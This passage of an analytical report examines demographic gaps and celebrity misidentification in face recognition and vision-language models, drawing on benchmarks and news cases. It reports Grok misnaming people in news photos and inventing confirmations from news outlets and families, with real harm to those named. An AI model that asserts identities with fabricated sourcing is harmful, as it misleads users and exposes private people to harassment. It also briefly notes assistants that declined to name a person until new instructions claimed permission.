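Finally, using a single threshold for all groups turns differences between their scores into errors. If a group's scores are too high, both for photos of the same person and for photos of different people, the group will have many false matches and few misses. Asian men in the British test fit this pattern, with the second-highest false alarm rate at 0.8 and the lowest miss rate at 0.9. A higher threshold for them alone would have brought them closer to the other groups.

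At a threshold of 0.7, 27% of searches for unlisted black men produced a false alarm, compared with 8% for white men. At 0.9, the software also missed black men more often than white men. Photos of different black men tended to score too high when compared, and photos of the same man too low. Changing the threshold for black men would therefore not fix both kinds of error, and the software needs to get better at telling their faces apart.

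Training data probably accounts for much of the racial gap in false matches, and photography probably accounts for part of the gap in misses. The gap in false matches between women and men is the hardest to explain, because it persists across different developers' algorithms even though the racial gaps in those algorithms differ.

### From visa photos to celebrities

Photos of celebrities are often sharp and well lit, and a service can store many of each person. This should reduce misses, including those caused by poor exposure of dark skin. Good photos of celebrities do much less to protect the woman in the holiday photo from a false match. The service could mistake her for the actor even in a perfect portrait, and storing more reference photos of the actor can make that more likely.

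Face recognition software may also be more accurate on celebrities than on visa applicants, because it may have been trained on the celebrities' photos. Even when the test photos are recent, like those of Knott and colleagues, the training data may include older pictures of the same people. A test with famous faces may therefore overestimate how well the software will recognise a regional television actor. It may also underestimate how often the software confuses two private people who were not in its training data.

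Private photos vary much more than visa portraits. Grother shows that both false matches and misses increase as a face turns away from the camera. He also gives an example of a very small image, 32 by 24 pixels, that scores as highly similar to another person's photo. Someone half-turned at the back of a group could therefore be more likely to be misidentified as a celebrity than the same person in a passport photo. False match rates are probably higher for such pictures than the rates NIST reports for good portraits, and the gap between demographic groups could be larger or smaller.

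The make-up of the celebrity list also affects who gets a wrong name. Suppose a list has 5,000 women of East European descent and 500 of West African descent. At the threshold in NIST's test, the estimated false match rate for East European women is about six in 100 million, so about 0.03% of those who are not famous would get a wrong name. With an algorithm whose false match rate for West African women is 60 times as high, about 0.19% of those who are not famous would get one, roughly six times the East European share. With an algorithm whose rate for them is only four times as high, the share would be about 0.013%, lower than for East European women.

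Government tests are therefore mainly useful for predicting which demographic groups will get more false matches for a given number of listed people. Nobody can apply the size of the gap in NIST's table to a celebrity service without knowing the service's software, threshold and list. The direction of the gap may not hold for vision-language models, whose gaps follow different patterns.

### Whether the gaps are now negligible

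The best software has arguably made these problems unimportant. Grother compares two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them with scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach. Grother thinks a leading algorithm will always find a person who is on the list if the stored photo is not too old and the image is reasonably good and unaltered, although he names twins and demographics among the caveats.

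The gaps can also be very small in absolute terms. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, pointed to false match rates below 1% in the 2019 study despite the large ratios between groups. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms in latest NIST* reports that in 2022 the French company announced near-identical false match rates across groups in NIST's one-to-one test. The Home Office intends to use an Idemia algorithm in its new national matching service.

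In NIST's example of an algorithm with small gaps, no group has a false alarm rate above 0.6% on a list of about 350,000 people. If the rate falls in proportion to the length of the list, it would be at most about one in 6,000 for a list of 10,000 celebrities, and few people would worry about a threefold gap at that level.

NIST's response to the argument that the rates are tiny is that they grow as the list being searched gets longer. This objection does not apply to the example with small gaps, which already comes from a search test.

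It is still only one algorithm, and customers do not always get the best one. British police continued to use software with a known gap for more than a year. Knott and colleagues note that NIST does not test cloud services, so a broadcaster can't look up NIST results for the service it rents. Celebrity tools may also use looser thresholds than NIST does. In the British test, a loose threshold of 0.7 produced false alarms in 72% of searches for black women and 8% of searches for white men. The gap disappeared at 0.9.

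A finding of "no statistically significant" bias also doesn't rule out a gap that would matter at scale. At a threshold of 0.85, the British software had a false alarm rate of 1.2% for black women and zero for white people. The National Physical Laboratory considered these differences too small to be statistically significant with 401 volunteers. If a celebrity service had the same rates and processed a million photos from each group, it would give wrong names in about 12,000 photos of black women and none of white people.

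The best algorithms show that large gaps are avoidable, and a celebrity service using one with a strict threshold might well give wrong names at nearly equal rates across groups. Its operator would still need to check misses separately, because at a strict threshold the British software failed to recognise 17% of black men and 1% of Asian men.

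## Tests of vision-language models that name people

Because vision-language models have no celebrity list or threshold to inspect, researchers have to show them faces and score the answers.

### Picking a name from a list

In the earliest of these tests, *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) showed CLIP about 8,000 celebrity photos from the CelebA dataset and had it pick the best-fitting name for each from a list. CLIP had not been trained specifically to name celebrities. The best version was right 59.2% of the time with 100 names to choose from, 43.3% with 1,000 and 42.2% with 2,000. Guessing among 1,000 names would be right 0.1% of the time.

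CLIP had to choose a celebrity's name for every photo, so all its errors confused one celebrity with another. When choosing from 1,000 names, it named the wrong celebrity for 57% of the photos. Some of these apparent errors may have come from wrong labels in the CelebA dataset, where Dooley and colleagues later found mislabelled people. CelebA also contains mostly lighter-skinned people, and Agarwal and colleagues could not control for race, sex or age.

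*Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) reports that CLIP named up to 88.7% of faces correctly when choosing from 500 names. The study used a different set of celebrity photos and averaged four phrasings of each name, such as "a photo of" and "a portrait photo of", so the difference between the two results does not measure how much CLIP has improved. It also converted face vectors from other networks into a form that could be matched with written names, and this matching identified people far more often than chance. An operator could therefore set up a celebrity search by typing in names, without collecting reference photos.

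### Nationality and fame

People who ask an assistant about a photo rarely supply a list of candidates, so the model has to produce the name itself. Peinl and Tischler (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Language Models on German Factual Data*, tested this on 14 open models with 153 photos of German celebrities, such as the singer Helene Fischer and the footballer Toni Kroos, and 99 of international ones, such as Beyoncé and Usain Bolt. Three language models judged whether each answer was right. The table shows the results for five of the models on questions asked in English.

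| Model | German celebrities named | International celebrities named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 17.2% | 92.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 9.4% | 84.8% |
| Pixtral 12B | 6.5% | 80.8% |
| InternVL 2.5 38B | 3.9% | 48.5% |
| MiniCPM 2.6 | 0.0% | 24.2% |

Qwen's results were almost the same when the researchers asked in German (18.3% and 91.4%) as in English, so language did not explain the gap. Qwen also did well on German landmarks, naming 89% of them in the English test, compared with 97% of international ones. Larger models did not always recognize more faces. The 38-billion-parameter InternVL in the table named fewer international celebrities than the 8-billion-parameter version, which named 58.6%.

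Part of the gap probably reflects fame more than nationality. Beyoncé must appear in far more captioned photos than Helene Fischer. Peinl and Tischler acknowledge that they included some lesser-known Germans and did not test how many of the faces German people would recognise. A better test would pair each German celebrity with an equally famous foreigner. If the gap then disappeared, German television presenters would still go unrecognised, but the reason would be that the models are bad at recognising moderately famous people, and countries with small media markets would have more of those.

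*Benchmarking Large and Small MLLMs* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a much smaller test, using photos of 15 celebrities from around the world. LLaVA-NeXT named five of the nine Western celebrities, including Steve Jobs, but none of the Asian ones, who included the South Korean singer IU. With so few photos, a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 25.

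Models do not always recognise Asian celebrities least accurately, however. In a pilot by Shahgir and colleagues, two newer models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, recognised East Asian men more consistently than celebrities from other groups, such as African men, so the researchers chose East Asian men for their face-matching experiment. Which celebrities a model can recognise seems to depend heavily on its training data, so results for one model family are a poor guide to another.

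### Wrong names for faces a model does not know

How a model responds to a face it does not know matters more to a person in a holiday photo than how many celebrities it can name. The clearest evidence comes from InternVL3.5-14B, which failed a pilot test by Shahgir and colleagues. They asked it to identify 21 very famous people, with four images of each. It named Barack Obama and Donald Trump correctly every time and the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo once, but never recognised the other 18.

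The model gave 84 answers: nine were correct, 65 were wrong names, and in the other ten it said it did not know. It twice identified Lionel Messi as his rival Ronaldo and once identified the footballer Son Heung-min as the actor Lee Min-ho.

The model gave wrong names for all 28 images of the South Korean band BTS, and most of the names were Korean. It answered "Park Yohan" ten times and "Park Yoo-chun" six times. It named someone in the band only once, and that was the wrong member. It apparently recognised a general type, something like a young Korean entertainer, and supplied a name that fit the type. In the terms of Doddington's zoo, Park Yohan is a lamb, someone whose name the system gives to many other people. The model might well give a private Korean man with a fashionable haircut the same name, though the researchers did not test any private people.

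This test was small, and some of the likenesses may have been poor because an image generator made the test images from one photo of each person, changing the clothes, hair and lighting. The instructions also required the model to answer "The person in the image is", followed by a name, with no other text. This pushes a model towards naming somebody, although InternVL3.5 still answered that it did not know Jackie Chan in three of his four images.

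Versions of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 between them recognised all seven members of BTS, so the likenesses must have been good enough for some models to identify. That test was easier, since the question was more open and one correct answer out of four was enough. But the result suggests that InternVL3.5's failure was largely due to the model itself, and other models may not share it.

### Commercial assistants and newer models

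Commercial assistants differ in whether they will name people in photos. In July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5-VL all named Barack Obama from a 2008 campaign photo, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did not. In a photo of Mark Zuckerberg walking with his wife, Priscilla Chan, Mistral misidentified Chan as Sheryl Sandberg, who does not resemble her but worked with Zuckerberg for years and often appears in photos with him. For a new *Fantastic Four* poster, Mistral listed mostly actors from the earlier films, while Gemini named the new cast correctly, although the poster was more recent than its training data.

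Mistral's errors seem to come from clues around the face. A dedicated system that compares only cropped faces would be unlikely to confuse Chan with Sandberg, because the crop would leave out the person standing next to her. The pictures illustrate this kind of error, but there are too few of them to show how common it is.

*Mandela-Bench* (2026) tests whether more recent models notice changes to famous images, and also records whether they recognise the subject. In the category for people, Kimi-K3 recognised 70% of 594 items, Gemini-3.8-Flash 66% and GLM-5.3-Flash 61%. GPT-5.6 recognised 63% of a smaller set of 185. These are not naming rates for ordinary celebrity photos, which might be easier.

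The models sometimes missed more changes with subjects they recognised. Kimi-K3 spotted 54% of the changes when the subject was someone it recognised and 72% otherwise. GPT-5.6 had a larger gap, 38% against 64%, but its set was smaller and the gap could have been chance. GLM-5.3-Flash did slightly better with subjects it recognised. If models do tend to overlook details that don't fit the name they give, they might also overlook the differences between a lookalike and the celebrity.

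### Refusal, ignorance and abstention

A model refuses to name a celebrity when it follows a rule against naming people, which developers usually justify on privacy grounds. It abstains when it is free to answer but the evidence is too weak. Ignorance describes what the model has learned rather than how it responds, so a model that has never connected a face with a name may abstain or may guess a name such as "Park Yohan".

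In July 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 could recognize Obama but refused to name him until new instructions said they had permission and told them how to begin the reply. A test that counts such refusals as recognition failures measures the developer's policy.

Feng and colleagues gave GPT-4V and GPT-4o no credit for any of the 15 celebrities in their test, even though GPT-4o responded explicitly that it could not answer. LLaVA-NeXT ranked first with five correct. This ranking would mislead a picture editor looking for the model that had learned the most faces, or a private person looking for the one least likely to misname them.

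The problem is harder to see in multiple-choice tests. On *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025), GPT-4o correctly answered 28% of questions about celebrities' identities, compared with 29% for random guessing. Yet it scored 78% on questions that required matching high-resolution faces. The benchmark marks a question wrong if it cannot find an answer in the model's reply, so GPT-4o might have guessed throughout, or answered 28% of the questions correctly and refused the rest. Narayan and colleagues found that refusals lowered its score on questions about age, sex and race, but they do not say whether the same happened with celebrities.

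Counting right, wrong and missing names separately would avoid much of this confusion. In the invented example below, each model gets 100 photos of celebrities and 100 of private people.

| | Celebrities: right name | Celebrities: wrong name | Celebrities: no name | Private people: wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 5 | 35 | 1 |
| Model B | 60 | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

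A and B are equally accurate, but an editor who files B's answers without checking them will file 40 celebrities under the wrong name and half of the private people under celebrities' names. C is the safest for private people, but its accuracy is too low to help with an archive.

The table does not show why A left 35 celebrities unnamed. One way to find out is to vary how well known the people are. A model that follows a blanket rule against naming people will leave a president and a minor actor unnamed equally often, while a model that abstains when unsure will leave the minor actor unnamed more often. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked models about people by name, without photos, and found that as a group they answered "unknown" more often for obscure people. But some models never did, and always produced a confident biography. The study counted a biography of the wrong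 person, however fluent, as a failure to recognise the right one, and tests with faces need the same rule.

Another method is to ask the model to confirm a name. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) counts a model as recognising a subject only if it says yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones. A model that agrees with everything fails this test, and one that answers at random passes only once in 16 attempts. The wrong names for a celebrity come from other celebrities, however, so a model could reject many of them by sex or age alone. *Mandela-Bench* includes a harder check, which pairs each of 40 recognisable faces with a wrong name of the same gender. Using the names of lookalikes would make the check harder still. A model that refuses to answer would fail all these checks, so researchers would have to record refusals separately.

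### Deciding whether two photos match

The friend could also give an assistant the holiday photo and a picture of the actor and ask whether they show the same woman. This comparison is much easier to test than naming because researchers can use the standard face datasets.

In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) asked 27 open models that yes-or-no question. Half of the pairs showed the same person, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and several models did no better. The researchers then tested eight of the stronger models on Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), a dataset with equal numbers of pairs from four groups. The table compares two of these models with two dedicated systems.

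| System | African | Asian | White | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 60.4% | 65.6% | 76.7% | 68.4% |
| Valley2 | 63.5% | 68.8% | 75.6% | 70.3% |
| Dedicated, trained on celebrity photos | 98.3% | 97.7% | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| Dedicated, trained on synthetic faces | 88.3% | 83.0% | 84.3% | 78.0% |

All eight vision-language models were most accurate with white faces, and seven were least accurate with African faces. The first dedicated system had an advantage because it had trained on the collection that RFW's photos come from. The second had trained only on synthetic faces but was still more accurate than every vision-language model in every group. Its own accuracy was highest with African faces, which suggests that the faces themselves do not determine which groups are recognized most accurately.

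Öztürk and colleagues asked small models to score pairs of faces from 0 to 100 and found that the ranking of demographic groups by error rate can change between datasets, even for the same model. All eight usable models had their highest equal error rates with African faces on the RFW dataset, but five of the eight had their highest with white faces on IJB-C. Qwen2-VL-7B's equal error rates on RFW were 39.6% for African faces and 34.6% for white faces, but on IJB-C they were 6.3% and 9.1%.

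The white and Asian results on RFW are uncertain because one of the two studies may have swapped them. In the 2025 study, Qwen2-VL-7B was wrong on about 34% of Asian pairs and 23% of white pairs. In the 2026 study, its equal error rates were about 24% for Asian faces and 35% for white faces. Other models show much the same reversal. The results for African faces do not have this problem.

A third dataset, Balanced Faces in the Wild, gave a different pattern. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, Elobaid (2026) had four models compare pairs of its faces. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 90% of pairs overall, but on only 80.1% for Asian women, compared with 94.5% for both black women and white men. Asian women also had the lowest accuracy with Qwen 2.5 Omni, at 58%. Indian women had the lowest accuracy with Gemma 3n (64%) and Phi-4 (55%). Elobaid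 gives the sample size as 120 per group, which would make Gemini's gap too large to plausibly be chance. However, the percentages do not correspond to whole numbers out of 120, so the actual sample sizes are uncertain.

Several differences between the tests could explain why they disagree. In IJB-C, the software averages its scores over about 20 images of each person, compared with fewer than four in RFW. Averaging reduces the effect of one bad angle or unusual hairstyle, and it may help some groups more than others. The IJB-C sample also had only about 670 pairs of African faces and 5,000 of white faces, so a gap of three percentage points is fairly uncertain. If the different people paired together in one group happen to look more alike, any model will make more errors on that group.

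The measured gap between groups also depends on how researchers turn a model's answers into error rates. FaceLLM-8B, a model specialised for faces, was right on 66% to 69% of RFW pairs in every group when it answered yes or no. But when Öztürk and colleagues applied one threshold to its scores, its false match rate was about 61% in the worst group and 13% in the best. Accuracy can hide such a gap because a model that answers yes too readily for one group makes more false matches but misses fewer true ones, and the two effects can cancel out.

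Fame may also affect the comparisons. RFW's photos come from a celebrity collection, and Shahgir and colleagues found that models match faces better when they can name the people shown. A model that knows more white celebrities could therefore match white pairs better by recognising the people instead of comparing their features. This might explain some of the RFW gap, but it does not explain the opposite result on IJB-C.

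A small gap between groups can mean that a model is inaccurate for all of them. On RFW, Ovis1.5 had the most equal false match rates of the eight models, but its equal error rate was 49%, barely better than chance. Vision-language models have demographic gaps in face comparison, but the worst-off group varies, and a company would have to test its own assistant to know how it behaves.

### Identifications the model does not mention

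In *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats*, Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models to estimate people's ages from photos. Gemma 3 estimated that the actor Will Smith was 50 in a photo taken when he was 32, and 50 was close to his age when the model's training data ended. The model gave the same answer after the researchers added heavy noise to the photo, while similar noise changed its estimate for an unknown person. It had apparently recognised Smith, without being asked to name him, and worked out his current age instead of his age in the photo. The researchers call this the identity shortcut.

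To measure the effect, they needed an age estimator that could not recognise anybody. They used MiVOLO, a specialised program that probably saw few celebrities in training. If D is the average difference in years between a model's estimates and MiVOLO's, then

effect of the shortcut ≈ D for people the model recognises − D for a random sample

The subtraction removes the ordinary disagreement between two imperfect estimators. For Gemini 3 Flash, D was 4.48 years for celebrities it recognised and 3.03 for a random sample of celebrity photos, so the effect was about 1.5 years. For Gemma 3 it was about 1.2 years. Four other models showed small effects or none. The random samples probably included some celebrities that the models recognised, so the true effects could be larger.

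Imgrund and colleagues looked inside five open models for signs that the models also "recognise" people they cannot know. They recorded each model's average internal activity for faces it knew and for faces it did not, then counted how many photos of unfamiliar people produced activity that fitted the first pattern and not the second. For photos taken from a video platform after the models' training data ended, the share was 17.7% for Qwen 3.5, 10.9% for Gemma 4, 6.8% for LLaVA 1.5 and less than 1% for the other two. For FG-Net, an older set of photos of 82 people who are not celebrities, it was 7.0% for LLaVA and about 1% or less for the rest.

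These percentages suggest that a model is treating a face as familiar. They do not measure how often it gives a wrong name, because they do not show which name it associates with the face or whether it would give that name if asked. The higher figures for the video photos are also hard to interpret, because the people in those new photos might still be in the training data if they had appeared in earlier videos.

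The researchers also tried to stop the models from using the shortcut. Telling a model to ignore who the person was did not help. But shifting its internal activity away from the pattern for known faces and towards the pattern for unknown ones reduced the average error in the age estimates by 10.8% across the models and datasets. On FG-Net, Gemma 3's average error fell from 8.4 years to 6.2, even though the dataset contains no celebrities.

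Imgrund and colleagues take this as evidence that false recognition was distorting estimates for private people. The evidence is only suggestive, because Gemma 3 improved the most on FG-Net even though none of its FG-Net photos had shown the pattern for known faces. The adjustment may have improved the estimates in some other way, or the test for the pattern may have missed many cases.

If the explanation is right, the woman in the holiday photo could be harmed by her resemblance to the actor even if the model never names the actor. Suppose she is 25, the actor is 50, and a website uses a vision-language model to check ages. The model might overestimate her age because it has mistaken her for the actor, and its answer would not show why. A rule against naming people would not necessarily prevent this, because the mistake happens before the model writes anything.

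### The missing test on private people

None of these studies measured how often a vision-language model gives a celebrity's name to a private person, which is the error the woman in the holiday photo would experience. None tested the models on celebrity lookalikes either. The naming tests used famous people, and the comparison tests gave the model both photos to compare.

There is very little direct evidence on lookalike errors. In July 2025, the six assistants that had received Obama's photo also received one of a man who was not famous, with an instruction to identify every notable person. None gave a name. When the instructions pushed harder, GPT-4.1 said it did not know and Claude described the man's jacket. This shows that current types of model can abstain, but a test with one ordinary face doesn't show how they handle lookalikes. InternVL3.5's 65 wrong names suggest that models may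 misidentify people instead of abstaining, although those errors involved famous faces and a prompt that demanded a name.

A proper test would need photos of private people from each demographic group, including some who closely resemble celebrities. Existing lookalike collections could supply some of these photos, but they come from websites that print the celebrity's name beside the lookalike, so a model might have learned to associate the lookalike's face with that name. Artificial portraits, like those Suchow and Gürkan gave to Amazon's celebrity tool, would avoid this problem but may not represent real people well.

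The researchers would also have to vary the question, because "Who is this celebrity?" implies that the person is famous, while "Is there anyone well known in this picture?" makes it easier to answer no. They could measure the effect of the surroundings by showing the same face on an empty beach and in front of a film-festival banner. They would also need to check the names without relying on the model being tested. Imgrund and colleagues verified some identifications by asking the same model in a new conversation whether the person was who it had said, but a model that mistakes a lookalike for a celebrity once could easily do so again.

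Such a test would have to be large. If a model gave no wrong names to 300 private people, its true wrong-name rate could still be as high as 1%. To distinguish reliably between a wrong-name rate of 1% in one group and 2% in another, researchers would need photos of about 2,300 people from each group.

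## Documented wrong names and the harm they did

Researchers who test face recognition count its errors but rarely study how a wrong name affects people. News reports and lawsuits document these effects, but some of the mistakes they attribute to face recognition were made by other software or by people.

### Celebrities confused with each other

In 2020 Microsoft's news site, MSN, ran an article about the singer Jade Thirlwall's reflections on racism and illustrated it with a photo of Leigh-Anne Pinnock, her bandmate in the British group Little Mix. Both women are mixed-race. The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s robot editor confuses mixed-race Little Mix singers* reports that software chose the picture, a week after news broke that Microsoft would replace the site's human editors. Thirlwall apparently assumed that a person was responsible, and complained that the media confused her with Pinnock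 all the time.

Reporters asked Microsoft why it was using software that could not tell mixed-race people apart. TechRadar's *Microsoft shows AI journalism at its worst with Little Mix debacle* quotes the company's later explanation that it was testing a feature that replaced an article's first photo with another from the same page. This explanation did not involve faces. Microsoft also denied that bias had caused the mistake, according to a copy of The Verge's report in the AI Incident Database.

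If Microsoft is right, the software never tried to identify Pinnock. It put her photo under a headline about Thirlwall, which made the headline look like a caption. This explanation served Microsoft's interests, but it is plausible because an article about one singer in a group often includes photos of the others. Either way, Microsoft let the software publish the page without human review. An editor might have caught the mistake, although Thirlwall's complaint suggests that human editors often made it too.

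Chatbots have produced clearer celebrity mix-ups. Many of the reported ones come from Grok, an xAI chatbot that answers questions publicly on the social network X.

| Date | Person in the picture | Name in Grok's reply | Detail that seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Political commentators Charlie Kirk and Candace Owens | Actors Tom Holland and Zendaya | Their engagement in January 2025 |
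| January 2026 | Erika Kirk, Charlie Kirk's widow | US Vice President JD Vance | A photo of Vance in drag at Yale |
| February 2026 | Zohran Mamdani, mayor of New York | Television host Jimmy Kimmel | None |
| March 2026 | The comedian Druski, made up as Erika Kirk | Erika Kirk | Blonde hair, blue eyes and make-up |

The Express Tribune's *From politics to pop culture* (2025) reports that Grok's answer about Kirk and Owens confused users. In the reply that Sportskeeda quotes, Grok cited People and TMZ for Holland and Zendaya's engagement. Those citations made the answer sound as if somebody had checked it, but news about the couple is no evidence that a photo shows them.

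The answer about Vance also drew support from a real 2012 photo of him in drag. A user had posted pictures of Vance and Erika Kirk and asked whether the two looked related. Somebody had digitally removed Vance's facial hair, according to The Daily Beast's *Musk’s Rogue AI Chatbot Brands Trump a Pedophile*. Grok replied that both pictures showed Vance. The altered photo and the question about resemblance may have encouraged this answer, but IBTimes UK's *Is Grok Going Rogue?* reports that Grok also named Vance when another user posted a photo of Erika Kirk alone and asked who it was.

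Mamdani's case also began with a question about family resemblance. A user marked the eyebrows and mouths in photos of Mamdani and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and asked how likely it was that they were related. Futurism's *Grok's Analysis of Whether Mamdani Is Related to Epstein* reports that Grok misidentified Mamdani as Kimmel and corrected the error only when prompted.

Druski's sketch is the closest of these cases to a lookalike test, because the comedian was trying to resemble Erika Kirk. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Fails to Distinguish Druski Skit*, Forbes gave the same image to four AI assistants. Grok named Erika Kirk and cited a Fortune article. Google's Gemini recognised a parody, but took it for Charlie Kirk's face on the body of the YouTuber Trisha Paytas. Claude and ChatGPT declined to identify anyone. Their refusals avoided a wrong name but do not show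 whether either model could tell Druski from Erika Kirk.

Most of these mix-ups led to ridicule of Grok more than harm to the people misidentified. The mistake about Druski's sketch could have done more damage, because anyone who believed Grok would have thought that a recent widow was behaving like the caricature of her. The reply's confident tone probably made matters worse, since it listed matching features as if it had come from a careful comparison.

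Software could also link a celebrity to a crime, as Amazon's tool did with Bob Ross, though only in a reporters' test.

### A film star's photo in a police search

In April 2017, New York police were looking for a man who had apparently stolen beer from a shop. The security footage was too pixelated for their face recognition software to return a match. A detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so the police searched with photos of Harrelson instead. CBS News' *NYPD Used Woody Harrelson Photo To Find Lookalike Beer Thief* reports that this search returned several possible matches and led to an arrest. The police also used a photo of a New York Knicks basketball player to look for a man wanted for assault.

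The software found faces similar to the probe photo, as it was built to do. The detectives made the mistake, because two people who both resemble Harrelson don't necessarily resemble each other. Cosine similarity scores two faces by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If the thief's vector is at an angle α from Harrelson's and a candidate's is at an angle β, the angle between the thief's and the candidate's vectors can be as large as α + β.

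If the thief and the candidate each scored 0.8 against Harrelson, each would be at an angle of about 37 degrees from him, so the two men could be 74 degrees apart and score only 0.28 against each other. The police had no score for the thief, only a detective's impression. A high score for the candidate would have made the match look stronger, but it would have measured his resemblance to Harrelson. A person checking the result against Harrelson's photo would also not have been comparing the candidate with the thief.

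An arrest does not show whether the software identified the thief. The man might have been guilty, and the police could have found other evidence against him, but the search was weak evidence.

### Lookalikes and impersonation filters

Social media companies try to remove accounts that impersonate celebrities, and sometimes remove honest lookalikes as well. Digital Camera World's *Instagram banned a Cosplayer for looking TOO much like Benedict Cumberbatch* describes Peter Clark, who resembles the actor in everyday life and dresses up as Doctor Strange, one of Cumberbatch's characters. Instagram disabled Clark's account for allegedly pretending to be somebody else. The reason may have been Clark's face or the account's name, "Cumbermatch".

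Tribute performers have reported many similar bans. Gray (2023), in *'I had a big cry'*, interviewed Kelly O'Brien, whose Dolly Parton show is endorsed by Parton, after Facebook and Instagram closed her accounts. BBC's *Dolly Parton, Britney Spears and Taylor Swift tribute acts stage protest* reports that the accounts had thousands of followers and that performers took their complaint to the office of Meta, which owns both platforms. A Shania Twain tribute singer told the BBC that after a ban she could not promote her shows and people could not contact her. According to Complete Music Update, Meta conceded that it had wrongly removed some accounts and that "our technology sometimes makes mistakes".

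There is no evidence that Meta's software compared anyone's face before these bans, so they may not have been false matches. In October 2024, well after O'Brien lost her accounts, Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams* (2024) described face matching for impostor accounts as something the company was still exploring. A tribute act's page contains the star's name and songs, so a filter could flag it without analyzing any photos. *An Indiana lawyer named Mark Zuckerberg is suing Meta* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes a man who says Facebook repeatedly disabled his account for "impersonating a celebrity". He has the same name as Meta's founder, so his account could be flagged without any facial resemblance.

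Meta now uses face recognition against impostors. If its systems suspect that an ad is a scam using a public figure's image, they compare the face in the ad with the public figure's profile pictures. If the faces match, Meta blocks the ad only after confirming that it is a scam. In September 2025 the company expanded its use of face recognition against suspicious accounts in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. It says that in testing the technology more than doubled the number of celebrity scam ads it could detect and remove, but it publishes no false match rate and concedes that "we won't always get it right".

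Meta says it protects nearly 500,000 public figures. Suppose hypothetically that its false match rate is one in ten million and everybody belongs to the same demographic group. A search against all 500,000 would falsely match about 5% of strangers. If the software compares the face only with the one celebrity the ad seems to feature, an ordinary stranger has almost no chance of a false match.

That narrower comparison would not protect a tribute singer. If the filter flags a page as suspicious because it uses Dolly Parton's name, it will compare the performer with the celebrity she is dressed to resemble. The name and the face would then both seem to confirm an impersonation, although her tribute act innocently explains both. Only the check for an actual scam would help her.

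The platform closes the account without ever showing the user a similarity score, and the user then has to prove the mistake. For O'Brien, the closure meant losing a way to advertise her work.

A filter can also fail the real celebrity. If Meta's software misses a singer's face in a scam ad, the ad may stay up and keep using the singer's reputation. The matching does not protect celebrities outside those 500,000 people. A platform may also mistake a celebrity's real account for an impostor's. In *Sam Smith banned from dating apps after catfish mix-up* (2023), the singer says Tinder and Hinge removed their profile because the companies suspected an impostor. Smith had not verified the profile, and nothing suggests that either company used face recognition.

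Software that fails to recognize celebrities can also harm them in ways they would not normally discover. A regional actor whom an archive's software cannot name may appear in fewer retrospectives, and an athlete may lose a chance to license old footage. A confident wrong name could do more harm than no name, because an archivist who sees a name has less reason to look again.

### Private people named from news photos

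Reports of a private person being misidentified as a film star are hard to find outside tests. Reporters have more often documented chatbots naming the wrong person in news photos, which can lead to threats against the person named.

Ahmed al Ahmed's case comes closest to the holiday photo, because Grok gave him the name of someone the public already knew. In December 2025 he took a gun from one of the attackers in a mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney. The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* reports that Grok identified a picture of him as an Israeli whom Hamas had held hostage for more than 700 days. IBTimes UK's *Grok Gets Bondi Beach Shooting Wrong* quotes a reply in which Grok named the hostage as Guy Gilboa-Dalal, "confirmed by his family and multiple sources".

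This was probably not a simple lookalike error. Grok also described a video of al Ahmed's struggle with the attacker as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree. The model may have taken the name from other posts about an attack on a Jewish festival. The false confirmation made the answer more persuasive, and readers who believed it would not have credited al Ahmed for what he did. Grok also labelled a photo of an injured survivor as staged or fake, which helped people spread the claim that he was an actor.

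After Charlie Kirk was fatally shot in Utah in September 2025, thousands of posts falsely named Michael Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto, as the killer. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Canadian man falsely named as Charlie Kirk’s shooter on social media* (2025) attributes the error to Mallinson's resemblance to a man police had briefly detained. The rumour apparently began with an account posing as a Nevada television station, and one post repeating it received nearly three million views. The article does not explain how anyone found Mallinson's photo, so it is unclear whether a face search was involved.

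Grok gave users a reason to believe a rumour it had not started. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) reports that when users asked whether the claim was true, Grok replied that CNN, The New York Times and Fox News had verified reports naming Mallinson, and that the photo "appears to show him at the scene". None of those outlets had named him as the suspect. Other replies from Grok called the connection unconfirmed or discredited, so the answer a user saw depended partly on chance.

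Strangers sent Mallinson messages calling him a "savage". He reported the matter to the police and tried to remove himself from all social media, which he had used to help people with a rare form of arthritis. The people who wrote the posts and messages directly caused this harm. Grok's invented sources probably worsened it by making a rumour look like the conclusion of three newsrooms.

In January 2026 a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Users on X asked Grok to "unmask" the agent, and PolitiFact confirmed that Grok had produced images in response and that they were fictional. The mask hid the features that would have identified the agent, so the software had to make them up. As in the Harrelson search, people substituted another face for one they could not see and then treated it as evidence.

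The invented face circulated with the name Steve Grove. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent involved in shooting* (2026) reports that the name's origin was unclear, so there is no good reason to attribute it to Grok. At least two men with that name faced online attacks. One was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, whose staff had to deny any connection with the agent. The other, Steven Grove, owned a gun shop in Missouri and pointed out that he had 20 inches of hair.

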